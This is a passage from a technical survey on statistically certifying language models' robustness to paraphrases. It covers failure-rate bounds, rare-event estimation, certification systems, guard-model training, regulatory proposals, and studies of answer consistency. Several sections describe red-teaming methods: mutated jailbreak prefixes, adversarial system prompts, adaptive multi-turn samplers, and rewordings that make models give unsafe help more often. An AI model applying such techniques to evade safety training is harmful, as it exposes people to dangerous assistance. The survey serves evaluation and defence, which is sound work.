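For small failure rates, this allowance can use up the whole target. Suppose the labelled set contains 500 good outputs, of which the judge flags 2%, and 50 bad ones, of which it flags 90%. With 10,000 judged paraphrases and a target of 1%, a model earns a certificate under the formula from Feng and colleagues if the judge flags fewer than about 1.8% of the paraphrases. The judge would flag 2% of a perfect model's outputs on average, so the model would fail this test more often than not.

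Feng and colleagues also derive a condition for when adding the judge's labels improves on the human labels alone. The judge just described meets this condition when the target is 25% and the true rate is 20%, but not when the target is 1% and the true rate is 0.5%. Their main simulations use a target of 25%. Their error guarantee relies on a normal approximation, which they acknowledge may be imprecise for rare failures.

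When failures are rare, it may be better to have people review every flagged output, since there won't be many and the review removes the false alarms. The review doesn't find failures the judge missed, so the tester still has to divide the bound by $t$, the share of failures the judge catches. If the judge catches only half, 299 draws without a confirmed failure support a bound of 2%, not 1%. Showing that $t$ is high requires a collection of real failures, which may be scarce for a good model. Even if the judge catches 20 out of 20, the tester can conclude only that $t$ is at least 86%, at 95% confidence.

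### Failures too rare to count

Bounding the failure rate at one in a million takes about three million sampled paraphrases with no failures. Several methods aim to estimate small failure probabilities with far fewer runs by recording how close each run came to failure. Of the methods below, only tree search gives a strict bound. It is a lower bound on the failure probability, so it can prove that a model sometimes fails but not that it is safe.

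**Multi-level splitting** estimates how likely a rare event is by breaking it into a chain of more common ones. Webb and colleagues introduced it to research on neural network robustness. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it to estimate how often a prompt sends a model into a repetitive loop.

1. Draw 1,000 prompts and score each reply from 0 to 1 for repetitiveness.
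2. Keep the prompts with the 100 highest scores. The lowest of these scores becomes a cut-off that about one prompt in ten exceeds.
3. Make small random changes to the surviving prompts until there are 1,000 again, undoing any change that takes the score below the cut-off.
4. Repeat with a higher cut-off each time until at least a tenth of the prompts reach the target score, then multiply the shares.

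For Qwen3-14B, the cut-offs were 0.382, 0.566 and 0.646, and 41% of the last group reached the target of 0.99. The estimate from 3,700 runs is $0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.1 \times 0.41$, or about 4 in 10,000. On average, 3,700 independent draws would have produced one or two such replies.

This estimate has no guaranteed margin of error. The prompts in each group descend from a few survivors, so they are not independent. Eshra and colleagues compared the method with direct sampling in four cases, and each time the average of five runs fell within the Clopper-Pearson interval. They do not claim accuracy for much rarer events, and they note that tied scores can bias the result. Parulekar and Liu (2026) use a related method in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* to estimate probabilities between $10^{-9}$ and $10^{-5}$ for small models. Splitting is unbiased under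 ideal conditions, but their method works on a fitted distribution of the model's internal activity, so its accuracy depends on the fit.

Applying splitting to paraphrases would take further work. Eshra and colleagues generate 40-token strings from random vectors, which are easy to change slightly, and the strings don't have to mean anything. A tester would need a way to alter a paraphrase slightly while preserving the sampler's distribution. The judge would also have to give graded scores, because a pass or fail provides no intermediate cut-offs.

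**RoMA**, Levy and Katz's method, extrapolates from a fitted normal distribution. For each randomly altered image, it records the network's highest confidence in any wrong label. If these scores are normally distributed, their mean and spread determine how often they will exceed the failure threshold, even if none did in the sample. The scores passed a normality test for fewer than 13% of the images. For the rest, RoMA first applies the Box-Cox transformation, which raises the scores to a power chosen to make their distribution closer to normal, and it returns no estimate if they still fail the test.

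Levy, Ashrov and Katz (2025), in *Towards Robust LLMs*, extended RoMA to two versions of BERT trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. When they swapped words for others with similar vectors, the scores were normally distributed for 81.60% of sentences with one version and 75.07% with the other. With typing errors, the scores failed the normality test even after the transformation. The estimated robustness was still close to the true value. For the better version, the estimate was 94.44%, and an exhaustive check of single-character errors gave 94.61%. But a failure rate above 5% is easy to measure by counting, so this agreement is weak evidence that the normal curve estimates rare failures well.

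The comparison of RoMA with an exact method on small networks has the same limitation. RoMA was never off by more than one percentage point, but the true failure rates ranged from 10.6% to 95.35%. An error of one point would be ten times a 0.1% target. Passing the normality test doesn't solve this, since a thousand scores provide little evidence about an event that happens once in a million.

**Extreme-value forecasting** also relies on a fitted curve, but predicts the worst input in a large collection. For each query, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate the probability $r$ that one run produces the unwanted behaviour, and convert it to a score $\psi = -\log(-\log r)$. They then fit a straight line to the ten highest scores,

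$$\log(1/n) \approx a\,\psi_n + b,$$

where $\psi_n$ is the score that one query in $n$ exceeds. Extending the line predicts the worst of 90,000 queries from a sample of 1,000 or fewer. Extreme-value theory gives some reason to expect a straight line, because the upper tails of many distributions take this form.

In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecast of $r$ for the worst query was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, whereas a 95% upper bound may be too low at most 5% of the time. Jones and colleagues attach no margin of error to their forecasts, and they assume that later queries come from the same distribution. If the queries were paraphrases, a company could use such a forecast to learn that one of its users' many wordings will probably cause a failure, but not to certify that none will.

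**Tree search** examines the possible replies to one fixed prompt. A language model writes token by token, so its possible replies form a tree, and the probability of each branch is the product of its token probabilities. Nazeri and colleagues explore the branches that seem most likely to turn harmful and add up the probabilities of the harmful ones they find. Unexplored branches can only increase this total, so it is a lower bound on the probability of a harmful reply and needs no confidence level. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) also considers a single prompt, but it samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model and reweights the results, which gives an estimate rather than a strict bound.

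Nazeri and colleagues used tree search to prove that a small Llama model, when asked for the best ways to rob a bank, had at least a 1.3 in a million probability of giving a harmful answer at one setting. Ordinary sampling with the same budget found no harmful answers and gave an upper limit of 10%, so the true probability could be anywhere between the two. Tree search also needs the model's token probabilities, and Nazeri and colleagues leave distributions of prompts to future work. A strict upper bound on $p(x)$ over paraphrases still has to come from counting independent draws.

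### A probability about a probability

Mu and Lim object to claims that an input's failure rate is below some tolerance, which they list as "unverifiable from samples". They argue that in practice the guarantee becomes a probability that a probability is small enough, and that extending the claim to many inputs adds a third probability. They find this confusing and dislike having to choose and justify a tolerance and a significance level.

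One certificate reads, "With 95% confidence, a paraphrase of 'Are you a robot?' drawn from this sampler makes this chatbot fail with probability at most 1%."

- "Drawn from this sampler makes this chatbot fail" concerns one new text, produced, run and judged like the tested ones.
- "With probability at most 1%" describes the failure rate $p$. This is a fixed number, like the share of red balls in an urn, although nobody knows its exact value.
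- "With 95% confidence" describes the test. If $p$ were above 1%, a test like this one would wrongly produce the certificate less than 5% of the time. It does not mean that $p$ has a 95% chance of being below 1%, which would require an assumption about how common good chatbots are.

One probability therefore concerns the next draw, and the other concerns the 299 draws already made. An opinion poll with a margin of error has the same structure. The third probability appears only when the claim also covers a randomly chosen question, as a claim about the share of questions within tolerance does.

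No finite sample can establish the claim with certainty, as Mu and Lim point out. A chatbot with a failure rate of 1.1% would pass all 299 draws 3.7% of the time. The same limit applies to every quantity estimated by sampling, including their own alternative, "Tower robustness", which is the average success rate over random inputs and random perturbations. Its definition has no tolerance, but their computable bounds on it require both a tolerance and a significance level. Because it is an average, it also can't be used to distinguish model A from model B.

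The guarantee can also be given as a single probability, the chance that a chatbot passes $n$ draws and then fails on the next. If its true failure rate is $p$, this chance is $p(1-p)^n$, which is largest when $p = 1/(n+1)$. For 299 draws it is therefore at most 0.12%, whatever the true failure rate. This figure applies before testing starts. After a pass, the risk on the next draw is still $p$, so a chatbot with a 10% failure rate that happened to pass would still fail on one paraphrase in ten.

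## What is gained by giving up the worst case?

For a large chatbot, the worst-case question usually has a known answer. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*, reason that among so many possible prompts, some will always produce a biased response. A test that asks only whether such a prompt exists would fail every model. Asking how often a sampled prompt causes a failure has four possible advantages:

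- Testers specify a sampler instead of the boundary of a meaning.
- They can test closed models through the ordinary interface.
- They get a number, which they can compare with a threshold or with an earlier version's result.
- Developers can train a model to improve that number.

### Fifty prefixes and a bias detector

LLMCert-B, the system that Chaudhary and colleagues built, bounds the probability that a model treats demographic groups alike. Each certificate takes five steps.

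1. Choose two prompts that differ only in the group they mention. Both might ask the model to complete the same sentence about automation, once for a male subject and once for a female one.
2. Draw a random prefix and put it in front of both prompts.
3. Run the model on both prompts and give the two responses to a bias detector, which returns "biased" or "unbiased".
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh prefixes until there are 50 verdicts.
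5. Compute the Clopper-Pearson interval for the probability of an unbiased verdict, at 95% confidence.

The prefixes came from three samplers. The first strings together random tokens, the word fragments that models process. The second starts from a well-known jailbreak, a text written to bypass a model's safety training, then inserts instructions from other jailbreaks at random and replaces a few tokens. The third adds random noise to the vectors that represent the jailbreak inside the model, so it works only on open models.

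Chaudhary and colleagues certified 250 prompt pairs about gender and professions, and 48 about race. The table shows how often five of the models gave unbiased responses on the gender pairs. Each range in the last column runs from the average lower limit to the average upper limit of 250 certificates.

| Model | No prefix | Original jailbreak | Certified range, varied jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
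| Mistral-7B | 100.0% | 41.0% | 22–42% |
| GPT-3.5 | 99.5% | 50.2% | 44–67% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 99.2% | 74.1% | 60–83% |
| GPT-4 | 99.8% | 99.9% | 80–96% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 99.6% | 99.8% | 92–100% |

GPT-4's results are the best argument for sampling. It almost always resisted the original jailbreak, so it would have passed a benchmark containing only that text. Variations on the jailbreak produced biased responses noticeably more often.

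With random tokens as prefixes, all five models had a range of about 92–100%. No model could have done much better, because even 50 unbiased verdicts out of 50 give a lower limit of 93%. But these results don't rule out occasional bias, since a model that was biased after 2% of prefixes would get a perfect score more than a third of the time.

The intervals are also computed as if the detector were always right, but the gender detector matched human judgement in only 76% of cases. It flagged very few responses to prompts without a prefix, so it can't produce many false positives on ordinary text. It may still miss bias or misjudge the unusual text that jailbreaks produce. In several cases, models including GPT-4 and Claude refused to respond, and these refusals counted as unbiased.

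LLMCert-B can certify closed models because it needs only their responses. With two prompts per pair, a certificate takes 100 calls and one or two minutes. Voting methods such as SAFER and CluCERT also need only outputs, but to get their protection an operator has to run the model a thousand times or more for every user input. A sampled certificate requires no extra model runs when answering users, because all the testing happens beforehand.

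### Facts, conversations and system prompts

Several later certificates come from the same research group at the University of Illinois. In *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models*, Chaudhary, Jain and Singh (2026) draw prompts from knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. Their sampler picks a set of linked facts, turns it into a reading-comprehension prompt, and adds synonyms and distracting text. They report that this realistic noise exposed previously unknown weaknesses in leading models on medical and general questions. Theirs comes closest of these certificates to paraphrasing, but the sampler varies the facts as well as the words, so a failure may come from the question rather than its wording.

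In *How Catastrophic Is Your LLM?*, Wang, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) sample whole conversations. They connect questions of similar meaning in a graph and sample a path through it, so that each question leads naturally to the next. A judge then checks whether any response gives away a harmful target, such as how to make a toxin. Another of their samplers adapts to the model's responses, tending to move closer to the target after an answer and to back off after a refusal.

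For the worst model, the lower limit on the probability of a harmful conversation reached 70%. Claude Sonnet 4 and Nova Premier were the safest models tested, and Mistral Large and DeepSeek-R1 were the riskiest. Wang and colleagues take a lower limit of 40% to mean that at least 40% of all possible question sequences succeed. This is true only if the sampler draws every sequence with equal probability. Otherwise, a few sequences that it draws often could account for the whole 40%.

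*Lumos* offers a common programming language for such samplers. A tester specifies which items can appear in a prompt, how likely each one is, and how to turn them into text or images. The language then draws the independent samples that the interval requires. It can express the bias, reading and conversation certificates, and its developers also wrote new ones. In one of these, the vision model Qwen-VL gave unsafe responses with probability at least 90% in driving scenes with a right turn in the rain. Because the sampler is written as a program, other people can inspect, change and rerun it.

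With *BEAVER*, Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues (2025) remove one source of sampling error, the randomness of the model's replies. Like Nazeri and colleagues, they explore the tree of possible replies to a single prompt, always continuing with the most probable unresolved one. They keep two totals:

- The probability of all replies confirmed as acceptable is a lower bound on the model's chance of behaving well.
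- One minus the probability of all replies confirmed as violations is an upper bound on that chance.

Both bounds are certain, and they converge on the true value as the search continues. Wadhwa and colleagues call a prompt risky if the upper bound is below 90%, which proves that the model has a more than 10% chance of misbehaving. They sample only the prompts, drawing 300 combinations of a request and an adversarial system prompt for each task, and then compute a Clopper-Pearson interval for the share that are risky.

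In the privacy task, a model misbehaves if it outputs an email address from a leaked collection. With 95% confidence, at least 42% of the prompts in this distribution were risky for each of the five open models tested. For toxic text, the lower limit ranged from 14% to 90%, depending on the model.

This precision comes with drawbacks. The search needs the model's token probabilities, so outsiders can't use it on a model behind an ordinary interface. The experiments limited replies to 16 or 32 tokens. In the task on insecure code, the search left between 40% and 54% of prompts undecided, depending on the model. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the certified share of risky prompts may be too low but not too high.

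### Paraphrases as a special case

None of these certificates covers paraphrases alone. LLMCert-B varies prefixes, the reading certificates vary facts, the conversation certificates vary which questions come up and in what order, and *BEAVER* was applied to varied requests and system prompts. A pure paraphrase certificate is a special case of the same method, in which the tester keeps the question fixed and replaces the prefix sampler with a paraphrase sampler. The rest of the calculation is unchanged. The framework of Wang and colleagues includes a layer that can do this by rewriting each question, but their experiments use it only to add jailbreak prefixes.

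A paraphrase sampler is harder to build than a prefix sampler. Adding a prefix leaves the question intact, so nobody has to check whether it still means the same. A paraphrase can change the meaning, so the sampler needs a filter, and the problem of deciding where a meaning ends remains as a problem of filter accuracy.

Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, used a small language model as the filter and tested it on a standard set of sentence pairs. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted were equivalent, based on human ratings and the paper's working definition of equivalence. Keeping only the filter's most confident judgements raised precision to 92% but found just 6.5% of the equivalent pairs. About three-quarters of the test pairs were not equivalent, so the filter probably does better on sentences written as paraphrases, but it is still not reliable. One of the paper's examples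 rewords "Don't let anyone in" as "Prevent any unauthorized access", which would let authorised people in.

A sampled guarantee can tolerate a filter that accepts some rewordings that change the meaning. If 3% of the accepted rewordings do so, the measured failure rate differs from the rate on faithful paraphrases by at most three percentage points. But three points is a large error when the tolerance is 1%, so a strict certificate still requires a very accurate filter.

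### Which version is better?

Suppose a company tests two versions of a chatbot on 300 paraphrases. The old version fails on 12 and the new one on 3. Computed separately, the 95% intervals for their failure rates are about 2.1% to 6.9% and 0.2% to 2.9%. These intervals overlap, but that alone doesn't mean the test can't separate the versions.

But if both versions received the same paraphrases, the company can look at the ones on which the versions disagree. Suppose two paraphrases defeated both versions, ten defeated only the old one and one defeated only the new one. If the versions were equally reliable, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one, and the chance of a split at least this favourable to the new version would be 0.6%. This is good evidence of an improvement.

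Choosing the best of many versions needs another correction, because the winner may have scored best by luck. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) applies such a correction to guard models, which check whether text is safe. The method computes a Clopper-Pearson bound on how often each candidate prompt misses an attack, and divides the permitted chance of error among all the candidates. With 20 candidates and 95% confidence overall, each one needs 597 draws without a failure for a 1% bound, compared with 299 for a single candidate.

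Comparisons between models also require the same sampler and judge. Wang and colleagues' reactive sampler bases each question on the model's last response, so different models receive different questions. The comparison is still fair, but it measures how models withstand the same procedure, not how they respond to the same texts.

### Training for most cases instead of all

Developers often make image classifiers more robust through adversarial training. At each step, a program searches for the alteration that causes the largest error, and the network learns from that altered image. This training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images. Robey and colleagues proposed training networks to withstand most alterations instead of all of them.

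Let $\ell$ be the loss, which measures how wrong an output is, and let $D_x$ be the distribution of altered versions of $x$. For a tolerance $\rho$, define

$$u_\rho(x,y) = \min\{u : \Pr_{x' \sim D_x}[\ell(f(x'),y) > u] \le \rho\}.$$

With $\rho = 1\%$, $u_\rho(x,y)$ is the largest loss that remains after ignoring the worst 1% of alterations. Probabilistically robust learning minimises the average of $u_\rho(x,y)$ over the training data. Because $u_\rho(x,y)$ is difficult to optimise directly, Robey and colleagues instead minimise conditional value at risk, the mean loss over the worst share $\rho$ of alterations, which is never smaller than $u_\rho(x,y)$. The program draws several random alterations of each image, finds a cut-off that separates the worst losses from the rest, and adjusts the network to reduce the losses above it.

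They claim that this largely removes the conflict between accuracy and robustness. For the simple task of separating two clouds of normally distributed points, they prove that the accuracy lost to robustness shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$ as the number of dimensions $d$ grows, for any $\rho$ above zero. This happens because, in many dimensions, nearly all random alterations point almost at right angles to the direction that would carry a point across the boundary. At $\rho = 0$ the loss does not vanish, because an adversary can pick that exact direction. The proof relies on this geometry, so it doesn't extend to paraphrases.

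The method has both gains and losses on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs. DALE did best under attack among the adversarial training methods.

| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Images robust to 99% of random alterations | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.38% | 79.17% | 1.25% |
| Adversarial (DALE) | 84.83% | 82.90% | 50.02% |
| Probabilistically robust | 93.82% | 88.55% | 0.71% |

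The new method kept nearly all of the ordinary network's accuracy and was the most robust to random alterations, but it was useless against an adversary.

A later comparison, *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025), weakens the case for a separate training method for random alterations. It tested 13 methods across 229 image classifiers. Adversarial training usually did better against both random and worst-case alterations. The methods designed for random alterations were more accurate on unaltered images, and their results carried over better from training data to new data.

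In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang and colleagues derive a weighted form of adversarial training from a lower bound on the probability of success. Their method still searches for harmful alterations, but gives the most extreme ones the least weight. So a developer who only needs a low failure rate on random alterations may still benefit from training on deliberately chosen ones.

### Teaching guard models to ignore wording

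Pinneri and Louizos apply the idea to text. They study guard models that read a chatbot's response and score its safety from 0 to 1. One such model gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that." a score of 0.98, but "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations." a score of 0.41, which counts as unsafe. Their training method needs no human labels:

1. A language model writes several paraphrases of a response, and the filter removes those that seem to change the meaning.
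2. The guard model scores the paraphrases that remain.
3. A formula combines the scores into one target for the whole set.
4. Training moves every score in the set towards that target.

The choice of target matters because a guard model could become perfectly consistent by calling everything safe. Using the mean score as the target had roughly this effect, pushing scores upwards, and accuracy on a separate safety benchmark fell. Pinneri and Louizos therefore made the target depend on how the scores are distributed. If a few paraphrases score much higher than the rest, the target is the 25th percentile, close to the less safe majority. If a few score much lower, it is the 75th percentile. For a balanced set, it is the 40th percentile, which is slightly cautious.

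They counted a response as flipped if at least one of its paraphrases received the opposite verdict.

| Guard model | Flip rate before | Flip rate after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 44.5% | 24.7% | 72.5% | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 50.9% | 18.2% | 68.7% | 72.0% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 27.9% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 82.9% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 28.4% | 15.2% | 79.9% | 79.8% |
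| ShieldGemma, 9B | 29.8% | 15.7% | 47.7% | 49.1% |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 35.0% | 6.5% | 48.0% | 49.1% |

These improvements are hard to interpret because Pinneri and Louizos averaged the flip rates of three groups of responses equally, regardless of group size, so the result is not the chance that a typical response flips. They grouped the responses by original score as confidently unsafe, ambiguous or confidently safe. For the larger Granite model, the groups' rates before training were 60.00%, 23.55% and 0.06%, which average 27.9%. The safe group must have had more than 1,500 responses to produce a non-zero rate as low as 0.06%, whereas the unsafe group could have had as few as five. If most responses were in the safe group, the overall flip rate was far below 27.9%.

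Responses can also move between groups when their scores change. Pinneri and Louizos tested temperature scaling, which makes scores more or less extreme but leaves every verdict the same. It reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate in the ambiguous group from 50% to 3%, so this drop came entirely from regrouping. Some of the improvement from training may have the same cause, although the higher accuracy shows that training did change some verdicts. A failure rate over all responses, with a confidence bound, would show how much the training helped.

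They also tested styles absent from training, including legal jargon and pirate talk. After training, flip rates in the unsafe group fell for all six models, but in the safe group they rose for three of the six, including from 18.9% to 26.9% for the larger Granite model.

### What a regulator would have to fix

A bounded failure rate could also serve as a legal standard. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate and robust, but sets no numerical limit. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a two-stage certification process. A public authority first decides what failure probability is acceptable and which inputs the certificate must cover, including variations in phrasing. The developer then runs a statistical test, and the system passes if the upper bound on its failure rate is no higher than the acceptable probability.

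They compare this to setting a speed limit, where society accepts some accidents in exchange for mobility and someone has to choose the figure openly. The test needs only outputs, so an independent body could run it. Developers would have to repeat it after any material update or change of use.

Their worked example, for which they give no test results, is an automatic braking system with a limit from aviation of one failure in a billion hours. They suggest choosing the sample size with Hoeffding's inequality, which at 99% confidence requires about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ inputs without a failure. Testing that many at a million per second would take 73,000 years. The exact binomial formula requires 4.6 billion, or 77 minutes at the same speed. Even that isn't enough, because the limit is per hour and a camera takes many images in an hour.

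The proposal relies on RoMA, which needs normally distributed scores. When scores for text are not normally distributed, Levy and Perl suggest narrowing the inputs until they are, for example by replacing typing errors with swaps of similar words. The tool's statistical requirement would then determine what the certificate covers, a decision meant for the authority. Counting failures on independently drawn paraphrases avoids this problem and is practical for failure limits such as 1% or 0.1%.

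Under the proposal, the authority chooses the tolerance and the inputs, but it would also need to set the confidence level, the sample size and the number of attempts. Suppose the tolerance is a 1% failure rate, and a chatbot passes if it has no failures on 299 sampled paraphrases. A chatbot with a failure rate just over 1% has a 5% chance of passing. If its developer can take the test ten times with fresh paraphrases, the chance of at least one pass is about 40%.

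The same rule often rejects good systems. A chatbot with a failure rate of 0.5% is well within the 1% limit, but it would fail the test 78% of the time. Levy and Perl expect a repeat test to either confirm or defeat the original certificate, but under this rule it would usually defeat a valid certificate for that chatbot. In a larger test, with about 2,550 draws and up to 17 failures allowed, the same chatbot would pass nine times in ten, and a chatbot at the 1% limit would still have only a 5% chance of passing.

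For paraphrases, the authority would have to fix the sampler and the judge. If it publishes both, anyone can check a certificate, but developers can also train on the sampler's output, much as Pinneri and Louizos do. If it keeps the sampler secret, developers can't prepare for it as easily, but the public can't check the certificate. The authority would also have to define a material update, including whether a new system prompt counts as one.

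Levy and Perl want public deliberation to settle the tolerance, and regulators and developers to define the inputs together. Developers have to be involved because they know how people use their products, but they also benefit from an easy sampler. Wadhwa and colleagues suggest a less centralised arrangement, in which developers publish certified rates with a model and each organisation that adopts it recomputes them for the prompts it expects. A hospital and a toy maker could then use different samplers for the same model. This would help each of them decide whether to use the model, but a regulator deciding whether a developer may release it would still have to choose one distribution.

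## How consistent are current models under sampled paraphrases?

A regulator or hospital that sets a tolerance for failures needs to know what failure rates models achieve. *State of What Art?* (2024) introduced multi-prompt evaluation, which scores a model on several wordings of each prompt, and many studies have since followed it. Some report that models give conflicting answers to a quarter or more of questions when the wording changes, while others report almost no effect. Much of this apparent conflict comes from differences in what the studies count as a change and how much of the input they reword.

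### Steady scores, changing answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* tests 13 models on two sets of factual questions, SimpleQA and TruthfulQA, and two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MATH-500. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the paraphrases, and a filter removed those that shared 80% or more of their words with the original, so the remaining paraphrases differ by more than punctuation.

In the study, a model's accuracy averaged over all wordings was usually within 5 percentage points of its score on the original questions, and the largest gap was 7.3 points. Verdicts on individual questions varied more. The verdict on the original wording differed from the most common verdict across all wordings for up to 23% of questions, and up to 47.6% of questions received at least two different verdicts across their wordings.

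Both of those maximums come from Qwen-3 0.6B, the smallest model tested. GPT-4.1 was steadier:

| Benchmark | Accuracy, original wording | Accuracy, majority verdict | Original and majority verdicts differ | Conflicting verdicts in the set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 38.4% | 13.9% | 29.7% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 75.1% | 9.1% | 21.0% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 93.6% | 3.1% | 15.1% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 90.9% | 4.9% | 7.7% |

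A model's score can stay the same while its answers change, if as many go from wrong to right as from right to wrong. GPT-4o scored 79.2% on MATH-500 both with the original wording and by majority verdict across paraphrases, but the two verdicts differed on 9.7% of the problems.

The share of questions with conflicting verdicts is high partly because a single differing answer counts as a conflict. Like the all-$k$ share, it therefore depends on the number of paraphrases per question.

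Some of the changes on factual questions also don't affect correctness, because the graders used three labels: correct, incorrect and not attempted. Qwen-3 0.6B scored 0.0% on SimpleQA in every version of the test, but its original and majority verdicts still differed on 9.1% of questions, practically always because one was "incorrect" and the other "not attempted". Such changes matter to users, who would rather hear "I don't know" than a false date. But the 13.9% for GPT-4.1 on SimpleQA can include them, so it is only an upper limit on how often rewording changed whether the answer was right.

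On GSM8K, all 13 models scored 3.3 to 6.4 points lower when averaged over the wordings, but most of the loss disappeared under the majority verdict. Faulty paraphrases could explain this. If about one paraphrase in twenty dropped a number that the problem needs, every model would fail on it, and the other wordings would outvote it. Human annotators accepted 92% to 98% of the paraphrases as equivalent, depending on the benchmark, so some could be faulty. However, a stricter check with several judging models did not change the study's conclusions.

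Many models also answered some paraphrases of a question correctly after failing on the original wording. The study treats this as knowledge that the model has but doesn't reliably retrieve, and tries to recover it by having the model paraphrase each question before answering. This raised the share of correct answers on SimpleQA for six of seven models. But it made GPT-3.5 worse for most users. The model declined to answer far less often, so its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, while its correct answers rose only from 9.2% to 12.3%.

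Older models show similar instability on multiple-choice questions. Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues (2025), in *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs*, tested 34 models on six benchmarks, using the original wording and five paraphrases of each question. On average, a model gave more than one answer to 15% to 30% of the questions. Most models scored lower on the paraphrases, but their ranking barely changed, so the original questions are probably still adequate for choosing the best model.

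Some of these models seem to have been consistent only because their answers didn't depend on the question. Six of the weakest had almost identical scores on every benchmark, between 22% and 27%, as if each always chose the same option number. Among models with more than 15 billion parameters, the more accurate ones were also more consistent.

The kind of rewording matters too. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) tested 23 models on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam. Replacing words with synonyms lowered accuracy by an average of 7.7 points, while rearranging the sentences lowered it by 1.6. They conclude that models rely more on surface vocabulary than on abstract knowledge of language. But in one of their examples, the correct answer is "Hierarchy of needs", the established name of psychologist Abraham Maslow's theory, and the synonyms turn it into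 "Ladder of necessities". A student who knew the theory might well hesitate over that. At least some of the 7.7-point drop therefore probably comes from the questions becoming harder rather than from fragile models.

### Harmful requests in five forms

Rewording can also change whether a model helps with something dangerous. Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity*, sent 370 harmful requests to five models in five forms:

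- the original English;
- an English paraphrase, made by translating the request into a distant language and back;
- a Chinese translation;
- English with the noun phrases in Chinese;
- an indirect or hypothetical version, written by a language model.

Only the back-translated version is a paraphrase in the usual sense. All models received the same texts and ran at temperature 0, and a Claude model judged whether each reply gave usable help with the harmful task. Its verdicts agreed well with a human annotator's on a sample of 185 replies.

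The table shows the percentage of requests that drew an unsafe reply. The averages column gives the unweighted mean of the rates Zhou and colleagues report for the five forms.

| Model | Original wording | Average of five forms | Worst single form | Unsafe in at least one form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 7.6% | 8.8% | 13.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 5.4% | 5.8% | 7.0% | 12.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 15.1% | 13.9% | 15.1% | 20.5% |
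| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 14.9% | 10.2% | 14.9% | 27.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 18.9% | 15.7% | 20.0% | 25.1% |

The last column counts a request as a failure if any of its five forms drew an unsafe reply. This failure rate is 3.3 to 12.9 points higher than the rate for the worst single form. Zhou and colleagues conclude that testing only the original wording makes models look safer than they are.

This is true of pooled failures but not of the average, which is what a distributional guarantee bounds. For three of the five models, the original wording has a higher failure rate than the average of the five forms. In the clearest case, Gemini 2.5 Pro, changing the form made an unsafe reply less likely on average but nearly doubled the number of requests that got an unsafe reply in at least one form. No form was consistently the most dangerous. In 20 comparisons of a new form with the original, only six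 differences were statistically significant, and most of those were reductions in unsafe replies.

The size of the gap is more informative than the fact that it is above zero for all five models, since pooled failures can never be fewer than the failures of the worst single form. If a model always failed on the same requests, the gap would be zero. Zhou and colleagues calculate that if failures in different forms were independent, 26% to 58% of requests would fail in at least one form, depending on the model. The actual range is 12% to 28%. Each model therefore handles some requests badly in most forms, while the outcome for others depends on the wording.

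To find out how much of this was decoding noise, Zhou and colleagues sent the original wording of every request five times to GPT-4o mini and DeepSeek-V3. Nearly all of DeepSeek-V3's repeated replies differed in their text, but neither model went from safe to unsafe on any request. Decoding noise at temperature 0 therefore can't explain why 9.2% of requests for GPT-4o mini and 6.2% for DeepSeek-V3 were safe in the original wording and unsafe in another form. The researchers didn't run this check on the other three models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, which has by far the largest gap.

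Changes in meaning explain little of the gap. The judge rated between 82% and 94% of the rewritten requests as keeping their intent, and the indirect versions were the least faithful. Counting only the faithful rewrites lowered Gemini 2.5 Pro's pooled figure from 27.8% to 25.9%.

The instability also affects harmless prompts. When Zhou and colleagues rewrote 250 safe prompts in the same way, the models answered the original but refused at least one rewrite for between 6% and 18% of them. This seems to reflect a general sensitivity to phrasing more than a weakness in safety training, although the harmless prompts covered different topics from the harmful ones.

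The plain paraphrases alone would support a modest guarantee. GPT-4o gave unsafe replies to 26 of the 370. If those requests were a random sample of the harmful requests the model will receive, we could say with 95% confidence that it would reply unsafely to at most 9.6% of new harmful requests reworded in the same way. This bound doesn't account for errors by the judge. The requests also came from two public benchmarks, so they are not a random sample of what people ask.

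*OpenSafeIntent* (Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) includes 115 dual-use requests, which could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose, such as a question about a security weakness. Each request has four paraphrases. On average across 20 models, 53% of these sets of five wordings got only safe replies, 21% got only unsafe ones, and 25% got a mixture.

The mixed share overestimates the effect of wording by an unknown amount. Uppaal and colleagues ran the models they accessed through commercial interfaces at default temperatures, and didn't resubmit identical text for comparison. Decoding noise should matter most for dual-use requests, because the model is often close to the line between helping and holding back, and one extra sentence of detail can make a safe reply unsafe. The automatic grader also introduced error. Its harm scores for dual-use replies were about 0.7 points lower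 than human ratings on a scale from 0 to 3.

### Rewordings against a placebo

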